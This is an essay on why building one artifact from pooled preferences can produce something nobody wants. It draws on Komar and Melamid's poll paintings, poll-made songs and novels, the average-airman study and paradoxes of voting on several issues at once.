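# Why optimizing an artifact for aggregated preferences can yield something nobody wants

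## What it means to build one thing from many people's preferences

*America's Most Wanted* is a 1994 painting by Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, two Soviet-born artists in New York who had commissioned a poll on what Americans like to see in a picture. It shows a lake under a lot of blue sky, with some deer, a few people in casual clothes, George Washington and a hippopotamus. They included each of these because of the poll answers. The critic Arthur Danto remarked, "I cannot imagine anyone really wanting it as a painting," as quoted in The Attic's *Art by Popular Demand*.

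The painting is a deliberately comic example of an ordinary task. A council designing a public square and a company training a chatbot each have to settle on one thing for many people. Both may reasonably begin by finding out what those people like. They then work from pooled preferences, which are many people's likes, votes or ratings merged into one set of figures or one score. Michael Govan, who directed the New York arts foundation Dia, asked in his *Director's Introduction to The Most Wanted Paintings on the Web* what art would look like if it were to please the greatest number of people. Komar and Melamid's method fits a slightly different question, which is what a picture looks like when it contains as many as possible of the things people say they like. Much of the trouble comes from treating the two questions as the same.

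### Five steps

Building one thing from many people's preferences takes five steps. The first is to ask people what they want, which means deciding whom to ask and what kind of answer to request, such as a favourite colour, a mark out of ten, or a choice between two finished things.

Next, somebody combines the answers, which removes information about individuals. *This is Not a Book*, ARTMargins' review of the artists' own book about the project, describes a public discussion in Ithaca where Komar raised this problem. He asked whether, if he ate one chicken and Melamid ate none, the statistics would show that they had eaten half a chicken each. A statistics professor replied that his method dealt with chicken consumption in general, not with anybody's eating habits.

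The third step is to optimize, which means finding or making the thing that scores best on the combined figures. The fourth is to test whether people want the finished thing when they encounter it. Checking that it matches the figures is easier, but doesn't count as this test. The last step is to decide whether one output is right at all, or whether people would be better served by several, or by one made on an author's own judgement. A careful maker would think about this at the start, but the answer depends on what turns up in the other four steps.

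A poll-based painting and a chatbot both go through the whole sequence. Komar and Melamid polled people by telephone, combined the popular answers, painted the result, exhibited it, and settled on one painting per country when they repeated the exercise abroad. The chatbot's developer asks people which of two answers is better and uses those comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The developer then trains the chatbot to raise that score, tests it on users, and decides whether everyone should get the same chatbot. The two cases differ most at the optimizing step. In replies to letters from the public, which Dia posted online, the artists said they interpreted the results as a whole rather than following each question separately. Training adjusts a chatbot a very large number of times in whatever direction raises the score, without a person choosing what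 to leave out along the way.

### Preference orders and utilities

Danto's remark is about wanting, and the word needs some sharpening before anyone can check whether he was right.

A preference order is one person's ranking of the options from best to worst, with ties allowed. It must cover every pair of options and be consistent, so someone who ranks the lake above the forest and the forest above the street must also rank the lake above the street. The order doesn't show how much better the lake is. Showing that requires utility, which assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for the options the person prefers.

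If only the order matters, the choice of numbers is nearly arbitrary. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 for lake, forest and street express the same ranking as 100, 2 and 1. The two sets differ in meaning only if the sizes of the gaps matter, and the standard way to define those sizes is through gambles. A person with utilities of 3, 2 and 1 is indifferent between the forest for certain and an even chance of lake or street, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. A person with utilities of 100, 2 and 1 would give up the certain forest for a gamble between lake and street whenever the chance of the lake is better than 1 in 99.

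Adding utilities across people also assumes that a point on one person's scale is worth the same as a point on another's. Suppose Ana gives picture A ten points and picture B one point, while Ben and Cleo each give A five and B six. A wins on total points, 20 to 13, but B wins on votes, two to one. Perhaps Ana cares enough to outweigh the other two, or perhaps she just tends to use the ends of the scale, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

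### Four meanings of "nobody wants it"

According to ARTMargins, Danto titled his essay on the painting "Can it be the Most Wanted Painting even if nobody Wants it?" The phrase "nobody wants it" can mean at least four things. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo share an office with room for one picture.

1. It is no one's first choice. With every picture in the world to choose from, Ana would hang a Vermeer, Ben a Rothko and Cleo a photograph of her dog; they hang a print of a harbour, which all three like well enough. To establish this, one need only ask each of them for a favourite.

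2. Each person prefers some other available thing. The shop stocks the harbour, a portrait, an abstract and an old map, and Ana would rather have the portrait, Ben the abstract and Cleo the map. The evidence here is each person's ranking of what the shop really has.

3. Everyone prefers the same alternative. The shop stocks the harbour print with and without a hippopotamus in the water, and all three would rather have it without. This takes a direct comparison between the two prints, and a single dissenter is enough to refute it.

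4. No one would accept it at all. All three would sooner look at a bare wall. The evidence has to include an offer of nothing, because a ranking of pictures has a top even when every picture in it is dreadful.

The first two differ only in whether the comparison covers everything imaginable or everything on offer. Neither is a serious complaint. Almost anything that people share is no one's ideal, and the harbour may well be the best compromise in the shop if it comes second on all three lists. The hippopotamus print is different because all three people would be happier with the plain one. Such an option is unanimously worse, or "Pareto-dominated" in economists' terms. Refusal is a special case of this if the bare wall counts as one of the alternatives.

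A purchase shows that somebody found the thing acceptable at the price, which rules out the fourth of these meanings but leaves the others open. Melamid had seen this before the poll began. In a comment that The Attic reproduces, he said that the only shop selling paintings near the artists' New Jersey studio sold terrible ones, and he wondered whether the customers liked them or had nothing else to buy.

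Danto's own words fit the fourth meaning best, but they show only what one critic could imagine, which is weak evidence about a whole population. The qualification "as a painting" also matters. Dissanayake (1998), in *Komar and Melamid Discover Pleistocene Taste*, argued that the real work of art was the entire project, including the poll, publicity and book, and a person might want the canvas as a relic of that project without caring to look at it. Individual taste is also less predictable than critics suppose. One visitor, in a letter that Dia posted, said he had gone through the pictures from all the countries and liked France's *Least Wanted* best.

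### Kitsch and incoherence

Others objected to *America's Most Wanted* on different grounds. One, whom The Attic quotes, called it dull and predictable, the kind of thing one could buy at Kmart, then a large American discount chain. This is hard to reconcile with Danto's remark, because discount chains stock what people buy. The Kmart complaint is about kitsch, while Danto's bafflement is easier to understand as a response to incoherence.

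Munich artists and dealers began using "kitsch" in the late 1860s as a term of abuse for cheap artistic goods, according to *A Functional Model of Kitsch and Art* (Ortlieb and Carbon, 2019). The best-known early account in English is the critic Clement Greenberg's *Avant-Garde and Kitsch* (1939). Greenberg compared a T. S. Eliot poem with a Tin Pan Alley song, and a Braque painting with a *Saturday Evening Post* cover, and asked how one civilization could produce both. He traced kitsch to industrialization and mass literacy, which created a large new market for easy culture. He thought kitsch adopted new styles once they had succeeded elsewhere but stayed the same underneath.

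In *The Unbearable Lightness of Being*, Kundera (1984) wrote that the feeling kitsch produces must be one that multitudes can share, so kitsch must draw on images everybody already knows, such as children running on the grass. In his account, the first tear is for the children, and the second, which makes the thing kitsch, is for the pleasure of being moved by them along with the rest of mankind.

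The philosopher Tomas Kulka gives the most usable test for kitsch in *Kitsch and Art*. A work is kitsch if it depicts something with a stock emotional charge, the viewer can identify the subject instantly and without effort, and the depiction does not substantially enrich the viewer's associations with that subject. To explain the emotional condition, Kulka imagines advising a competent painter who needs to produce saleable kitsch. The painter should choose a kitten over a washing machine, because a fluffy kitten is hard to paint without producing kitsch, while a bad picture of a washing machine is just a bad picture.

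These accounts disagree about which subjects kitsch can have. Ortlieb and Carbon would limit it to subjects with a positive charge, which is hard to reconcile with the crying children and sad clowns on Kulka's list or the betrayed motherland on Kundera's. Schmalzried (2024), in *The Antinomy of Kitsch*, allows for a "sour" variety that draws on patriotism and revenge, and this seems the better view. She defines kitsch by its function, which is chiefly to let a large group of people enjoy their own emotions through well-established themes and styles. The accounts largely agree on the points that matter for pooled preferences. Kitsch wins quick, mild and wide liking through familiar subjects and stock feeling, and offers little to anyone who gives it further attention. The liking can be mild even when the work makes people cry because, as Schmalzried notes, another object could have set off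 the same emotion. If any picture of running children would have drawn the same tears, they don't show much attachment to this one.

So kitsch should do well in a poll, where faint approval from nearly everyone adds up to a high score. It also isn't something nobody wants in any strong sense, because people buy it and some enjoy it knowing what it is. Schmalzried points to the common talk of "guilty pleasures". Under the four meanings, the strongest objection to kitsch is usually that it may be few people's first choice.

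A work is incoherent, in this sense, when people wanted each of its parts but the parts don't make sense together. The University Art Museum, in a text on Komar and Melamid's project, observes that many people like pictures of historical figures and just as many like pictures of wild animals, but few would want George Washington pictured with a hippopotamus. ARTMargins describes the same fault in how the painted figures relate to one another. Washington's eyes never meet those of the modern holidaymakers beside him, so they seem to exist on different planes although they share a canvas.

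*America's Most Wanted* is both kitsch and incoherent. The lake, the deer and the children pass Kulka's test for kitsch, but the combination of everything in the picture does not. A comparison that Ortlieb and Carbon make with Magritte's *The Lovers* helps explain why. That painting shows a couple kissing, an emotional subject anyone can recognize, but Magritte veiled their faces, so the viewer wonders about the veils instead of responding easily. Washington and the hippopotamus have a similar effect. Painting out the hippopotamus would make the picture somewhat less incoherent and more thoroughly kitsch. Nearly everyone might welcome that change, so incoherence is much more likely than kitsch to produce something that everyone finds worse than an alternative. Incoherence can also occur without kitsch, as in a report that combines the most popular opening, which argues for a tax, with the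 most popular ending, which argues against it.

### Judging features and judging wholes

A feature is one separately described property, such as a thing's main colour, length or subject. Komar and Melamid's pollsters asked about features, and several people who took the online version of the questionnaire found they could not answer honestly. One wrote to the artists that her taste in brushstrokes "depends on the painting". Another said he might favour hard geometric shapes and darker colours when looking at a Diebenkorn, but would have to say soft curves and blended colour when looking at a Klee or a Morandi. Dia posted both letters.

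These two respondents lacked what theorists call separable preferences. Preferences are separable when what a person wants on one feature does not depend on the other features. A questionnaire about features is then enough to work out the person's favourite combination, but otherwise it may not be. Ten features with two possibilities each give 1,024 pictures. A person's ten answers will always pick out one of them, but it may not be the one that person would have chosen after seeing them all, or even one they would like.

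Dissanayake argued more broadly that people respond in art to the combination of qualities and to what the artist has done with them, never simply to the sum of the features they favour. She cited formula films that include everything an audience is known to care about, such as sex, riches and a villain. She was criticizing a school of evolutionary aesthetics that infers the nature of art from preferences for things like water and trees, but her argument applies to anyone who builds from a list. It does not show that features are useless. People can judge a whole only after somebody has made or at least sketched it, and their verdict on one finished picture gives a painter little guidance on how to paint the next. Answers about colours and animals are easy to collect and to turn into instructions, which makes them attractive to a painter starting a picture meant to please a thousand people.

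## Asking about features: paintings, songs and novels made from polls

Komar and Melamid hired Marttila & Kiley, a Boston polling firm, which interviewed 1,001 adults in the 48 contiguous states by telephone between 10 and 21 December 1993. According to the survey notes in Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted*, reprinted in the blog post *Komar & Melamid* (2009), the sample of households was random and included those with unlisted numbers, with quotas for men and women. A typical interview took 24 minutes. The survey had 102 questions, according to the Irish Times' *All in the best possible taste*. Melamid told The Nation (1994) that the artists had spent $40,000 and had used the word "art" as little as possible, because it scared people who thought they knew nothing about it. So the interviewers also asked about ordinary purchases, such as how much appearance mattered in choosing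 a car, a winter coat or underwear.

Most of the questions about paintings offered two alternatives, and one was often much more popular. Dia Center for the Arts' *List of USA Survey Results* gives 88% for outdoor scenes against 5% for indoor ones, and 64% for traditional styles in the home against 25% for modern. Soft curves beat sharp angles by 66% to 22%. From a list of outdoor subjects, 49% chose lakes, rivers and oceans, and forests came second with 19%. Blue was the favourite colour of 44%, followed by green with 12%.

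The agreement surprised the artists. Melamid said they had first meant to paint different pictures for different income groups, and gave up the idea when every group turned out to want much the same landscape. But a tally of favourite features could not easily record some people's opinions. According to the survey notes, regular museum visitors and people with more money or education were less likely to state a firm preference and more likely to say that their opinion of a work depended on several factors.

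ARTMargins reports that 67% of the sample wanted a painting the size of a dishwasher, but that figure probably covers only the people who preferred larger paintings. The pollsters first asked whether people preferred larger paintings (41%) or smaller ones (34%). The dishwasher is in a list of large sizes, with a refrigerator and a full wall, whose shares add up to 95%. A separate list covers small sizes. The artists also made one print of the size preferences for a large painting and another for a small one, as the catalogue entry for Middlebury College Museum of Art's *Size Preferences for a Small Painting from The People's Choice* shows. If so, the dishwasher was the choice of 67% of 41%, or about 27% of everyone.

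The American figures on famous sitters are plainly faulty. In Dia's archived list, 1% preferred paintings of famous people, 4% preferred ordinary people and 50% said it made no difference, which leaves 45% unaccounted for. A digit dropped from the 4% could explain much of the gap. Dia Center for the Arts' *Russian Survey Results* gives 19% for famous people, 40% for ordinary people and 41% for no difference, so an American figure in the forties for ordinary people would be unsurprising, though this is a guess. The place to check the exact shares is the charts in the artists' book, *Painting by Numbers*. The 50% with no preference is in line with the answers elsewhere.

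### From the figures to a canvas

The artists had to make many choices to turn the answers into a picture, beginning with how much blue to use. The interviewers had asked which colour people would most like to see stand out in a painting for their home. The artists then produced what Dissanayake calls a "44% blue landscape". They used the share of people who chose blue as the share of the canvas to paint blue, although no one had said how much blue they wanted, and a person who loves blue might be happiest with one blue boat on a grey sea.

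The University Art Museum's own measurements don't support its claim that the artists sized every element in proportion to its votes. Wild animals take up 3% of the composition, although 51% of respondents preferred them to domestic ones. Only 12% named green as their favourite colour, yet forest and other trees take up 34%.

Some of the preferences were hard to satisfy together. Of those polled, 60% thought that the more a painting resembled a photograph, the better, while 53% preferred expressive brushstrokes to a smooth surface, "more like a photograph". Those shares add up to 113%, so at least 13% of respondents must have wanted both. A skilled painter can satisfy them, since a picture can look lifelike from across the room and rough up close. Melamid told The Nation that he had expected a small blue landscape to be easy, but it was "agony to paint", and he complained about the brushstrokes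 in particular.

The artists also ignored a clear preference about the picture as a whole, since 71% of people said they liked a painting to be as simple as possible and only 17% liked it busy. A lake with some trees and a few deer would have fit that answer and most of the others. George Washington is there because of a follow-up question, which asked people whether, if they preferred famous sitters, they would rather see historical figures or recent ones. Historical figures were chosen by 56% and recent ones by 14%. The children in the foreground have even less support, since 77% said it didn't matter whether a painting showed mainly children, women or men, and only 11% preferred children. The interviewers gave lions, giraffes and deer as examples of wild animals, so the hippopotamus seems to have been the artists' own idea.

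In each of these cases, the artists put something in the picture because people preferred it to something else, even though someone who would rather see a lion than a cat has not asked for a lion. When visitors to the Dia Center for the Arts website complained about this, the artists replied, in letters that Dia posted, that all the questions were hypothetical and that they would have left animals out if an overwhelming majority had liked abstract painting. So they gave the answer about style priority over the answers about subjects, and they could have done the same with the answer about simplicity.

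Many other paintings could have been made from the same poll. The artists invited one correspondent to make his own interpretation of the published results, and the Alternative Museum in New York showed other artists' responses to the survey. *America's Most Wanted* therefore shows that a picture can contain many popular features and still be absurd, but not that every picture made from this poll would have been.

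### Fourteen countries

Counts of the countries differ because the project kept growing. Dissanayake, writing in 1998, counted ten countries, including the United States. The project's home page, Komar and Melamid's *The Most Wanted Paintings on the Web*, lists fourteen: China, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Holland, Iceland, Italy, Kenya, Portugal, Russia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States. It lists the Web separately.

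The "most wanted" pictures from these places are very similar. Nearly all are blue landscapes with a few figures and local additions, such as Mount Kilimanjaro in Kenya or a water buffalo and rice paddies in China. Ross (1995) points out in *Poll Stars* that the Russian version has Jesus where the American one has Washington. The "most unwanted" picture in both countries is a garish abstraction with triangles.

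However, the paintings resemble one another more than the answers do. ARTMargins reports that the artists' template was an ideal landscape based on Domenichino, a seventeenth-century Italian painter. One visitor to Dia's site noticed that every country's picture had a hill on the left, which the visitor said no poll result could explain. The questions also changed from country to country. The Danish pollsters, who completed 505 interviews, said in Dia Center for the Arts' *Denmark* that they had altered many details, especially in the questions about colour. Some of the Russian answers hardly amount to preferences. Between soft curves and sharp angles, 3% of Russian respondents preferred curves, 1% preferred angles and 96% were not sure.

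Holland is the well-known exception. *The Peacock Problem*, a review by the philosopher Alexander Nehamas in *The American Scholar*, says that a survey established that the country's most wanted painting is abstract. But Moroney reports in *Holland's most wanted...; and unwanted* that 43% of 949 Dutch adults voted for pure abstraction, an unusually high share but not a majority. The artists "took licence" from that figure and, Moroney suspects, wanted variety. They painted a small abstract with colours in proportion to the votes, 31% of which were for blue, and used the simple, rounded and blended forms that majorities preferred. Moroney thought the result "consummately vapid" but found the least wanted picture oddly arresting. It combined a domestic cat, Bill Clinton, a nearly naked Christ on a frosty cross and a wintry New York skyline on a canvas two metres by three.

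The website's results departed further from the pattern. Dia Center for the Arts' *Web Survey Results* covers 3,001 people who chose to fill in the questionnaire online. Of these, 75% went to art museums more than twice a year, compared with 19% in the American telephone poll. The online version also let people answer "both" to some questions.

| Question | US telephone poll | Visitors to Dia's website |
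|---|---|---|
| Style for the home | 64% traditional, 25% modern | 13% traditional, 40% modern, 47% both |
| Setting | 88% outdoor, 5% indoor | 32% outdoor, 20% indoor, 48% both |
| Outdoor subject | 49% lakes, rivers and oceans; 3% city | 27% lakes, rivers, oceans and seas; 35% city |
| Manner | 60% realistic, 30% "different-looking" | 18% realistic, 82% "different-looking" |

The two groups differ so much that no one can tell how far the extra option changed the answers. Still, when nearly half of a group says "both", forcing them to choose would have shown a preference for outdoor scenes that many of them do not have. Neither question in the last two rows offered "both", so the differences there show that these visitors really did want different pictures.

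### Two songs and their predictions

In spring 1996, Dave Soldier, a composer and neuroscientist, extended the method to music with a poll on Dia's website that about 500 visitors answered. In the notes to Komar, Melamid and Soldier's *The People's Choice Music*, dated June 1997, he described the most wanted and most unwanted music. The most wanted song lasts about five minutes and uses three to ten instruments, including guitar, piano, saxophone, drums and synthesizer. Low male and female voices sing a love story in a rock and R&B style, with a moderate pitch range and tempo. The most unwanted music lasts more than 25 minutes and switches abruptly between loud and quiet, fast and slow. An operatic soprano raps, a children's choir sings jingles and holiday songs, and the orchestra includes bagpipes, accordion, banjo, tuba and synthesizer.

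Soldier predicted that 72% of listeners, give or take 12 percentage points, would "unavoidably and uncontrollably" like the wanted song. He assumed that taste for each factor follows a bell curve, with most people near the middle, and expected the forecast to hold even if the combination of favourites produced "sensory overload". He predicted that fewer than 200 people in the world would enjoy the unwanted song, provided there was "no covariance", meaning, for example, that people who dislike bagpipes are no more or less likely than others to dislike elevator music.

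Soldier gives no working for the second forecast, but such a number could arise as follows. Suppose the piece has 25 unpopular features, each of which puts off half of all listeners, independently of the rest. The share who can stand all 25 is one half to the 25th power, or about one in 34 million. The world's population at the time was roughly 5.8 billion, so about 173 people would be left.

Neither assumption is believable. People who enjoy accordions are probably more tolerant of banjos, so far more than 173 people would be left. The calculation also assumes that one disliked feature spoils the whole piece. Soldier can't have applied that rule to the wanted song, because if listeners had to like all ten features, and 72% liked each one independently, fewer than 4% would like the song. His mock-solemn precision suggests that he knew this, and the forecasts work best as a parody of reasoning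 from parts to wholes.

A writer in New Music USA's *Hate This Music—Please!* called it a fallacy to suppose that undesirable elements must add up to an undesirable piece. The writer enjoyed the unwanted music's variety, humour and repetition, and thought the wanted song was worse. Moroney reacted similarly to the Dutch pictures. Packing in everything people dislike produces contrast and surprise, which may appeal to a critic who has heard or seen a lot of competent, moderate work. But two critics don't represent the public, and their verdicts don't disprove Soldier's figure of 72%. A listener who hears the wanted song once on the radio might like it.

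### Two novels

The writer Tom Comitta repeated the exercise for fiction in *People's Choice Literature: The Most Wanted and Unwanted Novels* (2025). Comitta and Katherine Cornwall, a survey specialist at Johns Hopkins University, prepared 76 questions, which 1,045 Americans answered over two days in December 2021. *What Do Americans Really Want to Read?* gives the recipes for both novels, with the percentages behind them.

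Some of the wanted features had majority support. Realistic style got 74%, the past tense 67% and third-person narration 56%. Others won with far less because votes were split among many options. Thriller or mystery was the leading genre with 20%, and falling in or out of love was the leading activity for characters with 19%. As with George Washington, a feature could be included despite indifference. On the main character's gender, 54% had no preference and 25% wanted a woman, so the book has a heroine.

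*The Most Wanted Novel* nevertheless has a coherent plot, at least in outline. Comitta connected the winning answers into a story about a lovesick woman from a working-class family who gets caught up in a criminal conspiracy in Silicon Valley. Respondents wanted both new technology and characters who help others as spiritual leaders, so Comitta combined these in one character, a technology figure with a spiritual side. Because the 76 answers could not fill hundreds of pages, Comitta added about a hundred findings from *The Bestseller Code*, Jodie Archer and Matthew Jockers's computer study of 500 bestsellers, and then read dozens of thrillers and took online classes by Dan Brown and James Patterson.

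Komar and Melamid set their popular items side by side, whereas Comitta invented reasons for such items to belong together and borrowed the rest from a genre in which they already fit. The likely drawback is familiarity; Comitta describes most respondents as asking for "the same story they've consumed countless times". A maker who works from a list of features can therefore avoid incoherence, but perhaps only by relying on a form that readers know well.

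Comitta also points out that the wanted novel closely resembles Dave Eggers's *The Circle*, which Archer and Jockers's program had picked as the ideal bestseller. Since Comitta used their findings while writing, the resemblance is weak evidence that the poll was right. The poll and the bestseller study both favoured third-person stories about working-class characters in large cities, which is better evidence.

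Love was the most wanted activity in the poll, yet romance was the most unwanted genre, at 37%. Comitta suspects that people look down on romance because they associate it with women. That may be part of the reason, but the two answers are compatible even without snobbery, since a reader can enjoy a love affair in a thriller and not want a whole book about one. This is another case of preferences that are not separable.

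The unwanted recipe has a different flaw, because the least popular answer can still be one that many people want. *The Most Unwanted Novel* has short descriptions, which 46% of respondents preferred, and an unresolved ending, which 41% chose. Comitta filled out the book with replies to an open question about what respondents would commission from their favourite author if they had unlimited resources. These included "humans settling on Mars", "Sports Talk Radio" and a holiday romance between two strangers. Each was what one respondent most wanted, but it counted as unwanted because no one else had asked for it. The only reader Comitta quotes, who saw the unwanted novel early, compares it to several experimental writers attempting *Tristram Shandy* while high.

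### Where the method fails

People who took the questionnaire on Dia's site mostly blamed the questions. One wrote that asking whether he preferred wild or domestic animals assumed that there would be animals. A correspondent from the survey research unit at the University of North Carolina said that some questions needed "neither" and "both" among the answers, and that people who had already said no to a subject should skip further questions about it. Another visitor liked the Impressionists because they made her smile but revered the Old Masters because they made her think, and she said that you can learn little about what people want to see in a museum from what they would buy for their homes.

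Better survey design would fix most of this. If the interviewers had let people say they wanted no famous figures, the painting might not have included Washington. But extra options would not help people whose preferences are not separable.

Melamid also blamed the poll, telling The Nation, "I think it was the fault of the poll, not the people." The results had disappointed him because his conversations with people in Bayonne, New Jersey, had led him to expect something more interesting. He thought people lacked examples and perhaps the words to describe what they wanted, and he wondered whether artists should drive around the country in a van and work in front of them. His main evidence was the truck drivers and delivery men who had seen him at work in Bayonne and wanted to buy the pictures, including a young man who offered $1,000 for one that Melamid considered a normal, elite painting.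 This sample is small and flattering to him, but it does show that someone can want a particular picture without having been able to ask for it beforehand.

Other evidence supports him more strongly. Nieman Reports' *Who Knows Better—Critics or the People?* describes a public meeting in Ithaca, New York, where a man said he would like to see a realistic hillside farm in late autumn or early spring, with washing on the line and a car with a flat tyre in the driveway. In the telephone poll, he might well have answered "outdoor", "rural" and "realistic", which would have left out most of what made the picture his. The Nation's interviewers also mentioned that when the pollsters asked what people would commission if money were no object, the most popular answer was portraits of themselves, their children and so on. Pooling these answers can't produce a painting they all want, because many people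 may want a portrait of their own child, but no single portrait will satisfy them.

In her ARTMargins review, Svetlana Boym blamed the way the American painting was assembled. She compared it to a breakfast cereal with an extra helping of everything and no connection between the ingredients, and called its seamless surface a collage. She concluded that the most wanted thing, when calculated from polls, is "precisely what nobody wants", except the people who ordered the poll. Anyone can check her description against the canvas, but her conclusion is a guess about other people's wishes, and she gives a reason to doubt it herself. She wrote that the blue landscape stands for many people's everyday dream of beauty, and that the figures and animals merely make it strange. If so, people might want much of the painting and object mainly to what the artists added.

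Dissanayake argues that features such as water and open views become moving only when an artist adds pattern, emphasis or skill to them. Her objection would still apply if the questionnaire were fixed, the hippopotamus removed and the features fitted together well, because the artist might still have done nothing with them that anyone cares about. Her argument implies that viewers would be indifferent to such a landscape, which is a milder failure than the absurdity of Washington among the holidaymakers.

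The philosopher Denis Dutton later defended the evolutionary approach that Dissanayake was criticizing. According to Nehamas's review, Dutton's *The Art Instinct* treated the polls as evidence of an inherited taste. Dutton knew that the artists were joking, but he saw in their landscapes a longing for the savannas and woodlands of East Africa, where much of early human evolution took place. Dissanayake granted that the match was striking, since trees, water, distant views and large animals are what researchers in that field expect people to like. She also mentioned that the preference might come from Western calendar pictures, which have spread to countries as far apart as China and Kenya and would make such scenes familiar and typical everywhere.

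The polls cannot decide between these explanations, and they are weaker evidence for Dutton's than the row of similar paintings suggests. The artists' shared template accounts for some of the likeness. The visitors to Dia's website had the same remote ancestors as everyone else, yet more of them chose cities than lakes, and four in five preferred pictures that did not look realistic. Dutton could answer that education had overlaid an older taste, but his own fieldwork makes that harder to argue. Dutton (2009), *Art and Human Reality*, reported that carvers in a New Guinea village and expert foreign curators judged carvings by the same standards, while tourists new to the art chose badly. If taste converges as people come to know an art form, a telephone poll of the general public is a poor way to find shared taste. An inherited liking for lakes would also explain only why the lake is popular,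 and would give no reason to expect people to want everything else on the list in the same picture.

### Judging the finished works

Whether the public wants any of these works is a factual question that most of the commentary treats as settled. The artists came close to asking it in Moscow, where, Ross reports, national television asked several public figures about the Russian "most wanted" painting. An army commander approved of it, but a nationalist leader did not. Ross also saw that most of the paintings for sale on the city's streets were similar landscapes, which suggests a market for the type but not for this example with Jesus in it.

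The makers describe polls they took before starting work, but Soldier's notes on the songs, Comitta's essay on the novels and Melamid's interview about the American painting report no vote by a representative sample on the finished works. Mac McKean, a visitor to Dia's site, suggested showing people *America's Most Wanted* beside a Picasso, a Rembrandt and a Matisse and asking which they actually liked most. If the poll-made picture lost, he wrote, the questions might have missed people's real feelings, Americans might not know what they like, or there might be little value in making things to suit "conglomerated opinions". He asked the artists to tell him the result if they ever tried it, but Dia posted his letter without a reply.

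## Assembling the majority's choice on each feature

McKean's comparison requires people to look at finished pictures. The published figures from the American poll only allow an estimate of how many respondents gave all of the winning answers. Dia Center for the Arts lists eleven winning answers that could be combined in one painting: blue (44%), an outdoor scene (88%), lakes, rivers and oceans (49%), autumn (33%), wild animals (51%), a realistic manner (60%), a traditional style (64%), soft curves (66%), and people in a group (48%), at leisure (43%) and fully clothed (68%).

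If the answers were independent, so that people who liked blue were no more or less likely than others to like lakes, the share of people who gave all eleven answers would be the product of the eleven shares. That is about 0.11%, or one of the 1,001 respondents.

Soldier's notes on the songs use "no covariance" to mean that answers are independent, but real tastes seldom are. Suppose half the respondents are traditionalists, who give each winning answer with a probability of 80%, while the other half give it with a probability of 30%. Each answer then gets 55% overall, close to the actual average of 56%. If the eleven answers were independent, 0.14% of people would give all of them. With the two groups, 4.3% would, about thirty times as many, and nearly all of them would be traditionalists.

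Even so, about 96% of people would choose differently on at least one feature, which shows only that the picture isn't their first choice. The eleven shares add up to 6.14, so if the pollsters put every question to everyone, the average respondent gave 6.14 of the winning answers. This is true however the answers are correlated. If the answers are independent, the winning combination is also the most common one, because replacing any winning answer with a less popular one lowers the product of the shares.

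Combining the most popular answer on each feature is called feature-by-feature majority. The name is imprecise here, since five of the eleven winning answers had less than half the vote.

### The average airman

The same shrinkage happens with bodies. In *The "Average Man"?*, Daniels (1952) chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes from the records of 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He counted a man as approximately average on a measurement if his value was within about 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, a range covering roughly the middle 25 to 30% of men. Of these men, 1,055 were of about average height, 302 of those also had an average chest, and 143 of those also had an average sleeve length. After five measurements 28 men remained, after nine there were two, and after ten there were none. Daniels then checked one of the last two men on 100 further measurements, and the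 man was in the middle 40% of the population on only 62 of them.

Body measurements are correlated, since big men tend to be big all over. If they had been independent, Daniels's figures imply that about six men would have been left after five measurements, not 28, and that only about one man in 350,000 would pass all ten. The correlation meant that more men passed the first five, but still none passed all ten. Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, repeated the exercise with a slightly wider band. They found only three people who were average on every measurement among 6,068 in an American military database, and none among 2,391 in a civilian one.

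Daniels used means and the painters used the most popular answers, but the arithmetic is similar. How much it matters depends on how serious a mismatch is. A man whose arms are two centimetres too long for a shirt can probably still wear it, and someone who prefers spring may be content with a painting of a lake in autumn.

### A winner with no supporters

Correlation between answers can also make the winning combination rarer than it would be if the answers were independent. *The paradox of multiple elections* (Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour, 1998) showed that the winning combination can get fewer votes than any other. *Vote in Combinatorial Domains* (Endriss, 2008) sets out their smallest strict example, in which 13 people vote yes or no on three proposals. Three people want only the first proposal (YNN), three want only the second (NYN) and three want only the third (NNY). YYY, YYN, YNY and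 NYY have one supporter each. Every proposal loses by seven votes to six, so the result is NNN, the only combination that nobody voted for. If the answers had been independent, about two people would have voted for it.

NNN is nevertheless a reasonable compromise. Nine of the 13 people get the result they want on two of the three proposals. If everyone judges a combination by how many of its results they want, NNN also beats each of the other seven combinations in a head-to-head majority vote, which makes it a Condorcet winner.

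In a working-paper version of the article, Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker prove a more general result in the method's favour. If a combination gains a point each time it agrees with a voter on a feature and loses one each time it disagrees, feature-by-feature majority always produces the combination with the highest total. The total adds up a separate score for each feature, and the majority's answer makes each score as large as possible. So the method maximizes the number of individual wishes granted, which is a sensible goal. It goes wrong when wishes can't be counted separately, or when some matter much more than others.

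The working paper also examines about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County in November 1990, when Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions. No voter was on the county's winning side on all 28. Brams and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because there are 268 million possible combinations of yes and no, and anyone who abstained on any proposition could not match the result. The most common ballot was blank on all 28 propositions (1.75% of ballots), followed by "no" on all 28 (1.72%).

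Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are more informative. The county's voters approved two and rejected one, a combination that fewer than 6% of them had chosen, making it the fifth most popular of the eight possible. 26% had voted for all three bonds and 25% against all three. Brams and colleagues call the outcome a hodgepodge. It may have been, but low support for a combination doesn't by itself show that its parts clash. In 1993, for example, the US House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the NAFTA trade agreement. Only 18% of members voted for both, but each measure made sense without the other.

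### Everyone's last choice

Majority votes on separate issues can even select an outcome that everyone likes less than every alternative, as Lacy and Niou (2000) showed in *A Problem with Referendums*. The textbook chapter *Trouble in Direct Democracy* gives the example of three roommates considering a grill, a foosball table and faster internet. Dave's favourite combination is the grill and the table (YYN), Mike's is the table and the internet (NYY), and Pete's is the grill and the internet (YNY). Each would rather have any two of these than one, and any one than none. But they all believe they can't afford all three, so each ranks buying everything last.

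The roommates vote on each purchase separately, and each one passes by two votes to one. The result is YYY, which all of them rank last out of eight.

A pollster who sees only the vote totals, or even each roommate's three answers, can't tell whether YYY is a good compromise or a disaster. If the purchases had been cheap and each roommate had merely been uninterested in one of them, the votes would have been the same, but YYY would have given everyone two things they wanted and one they didn't mind.

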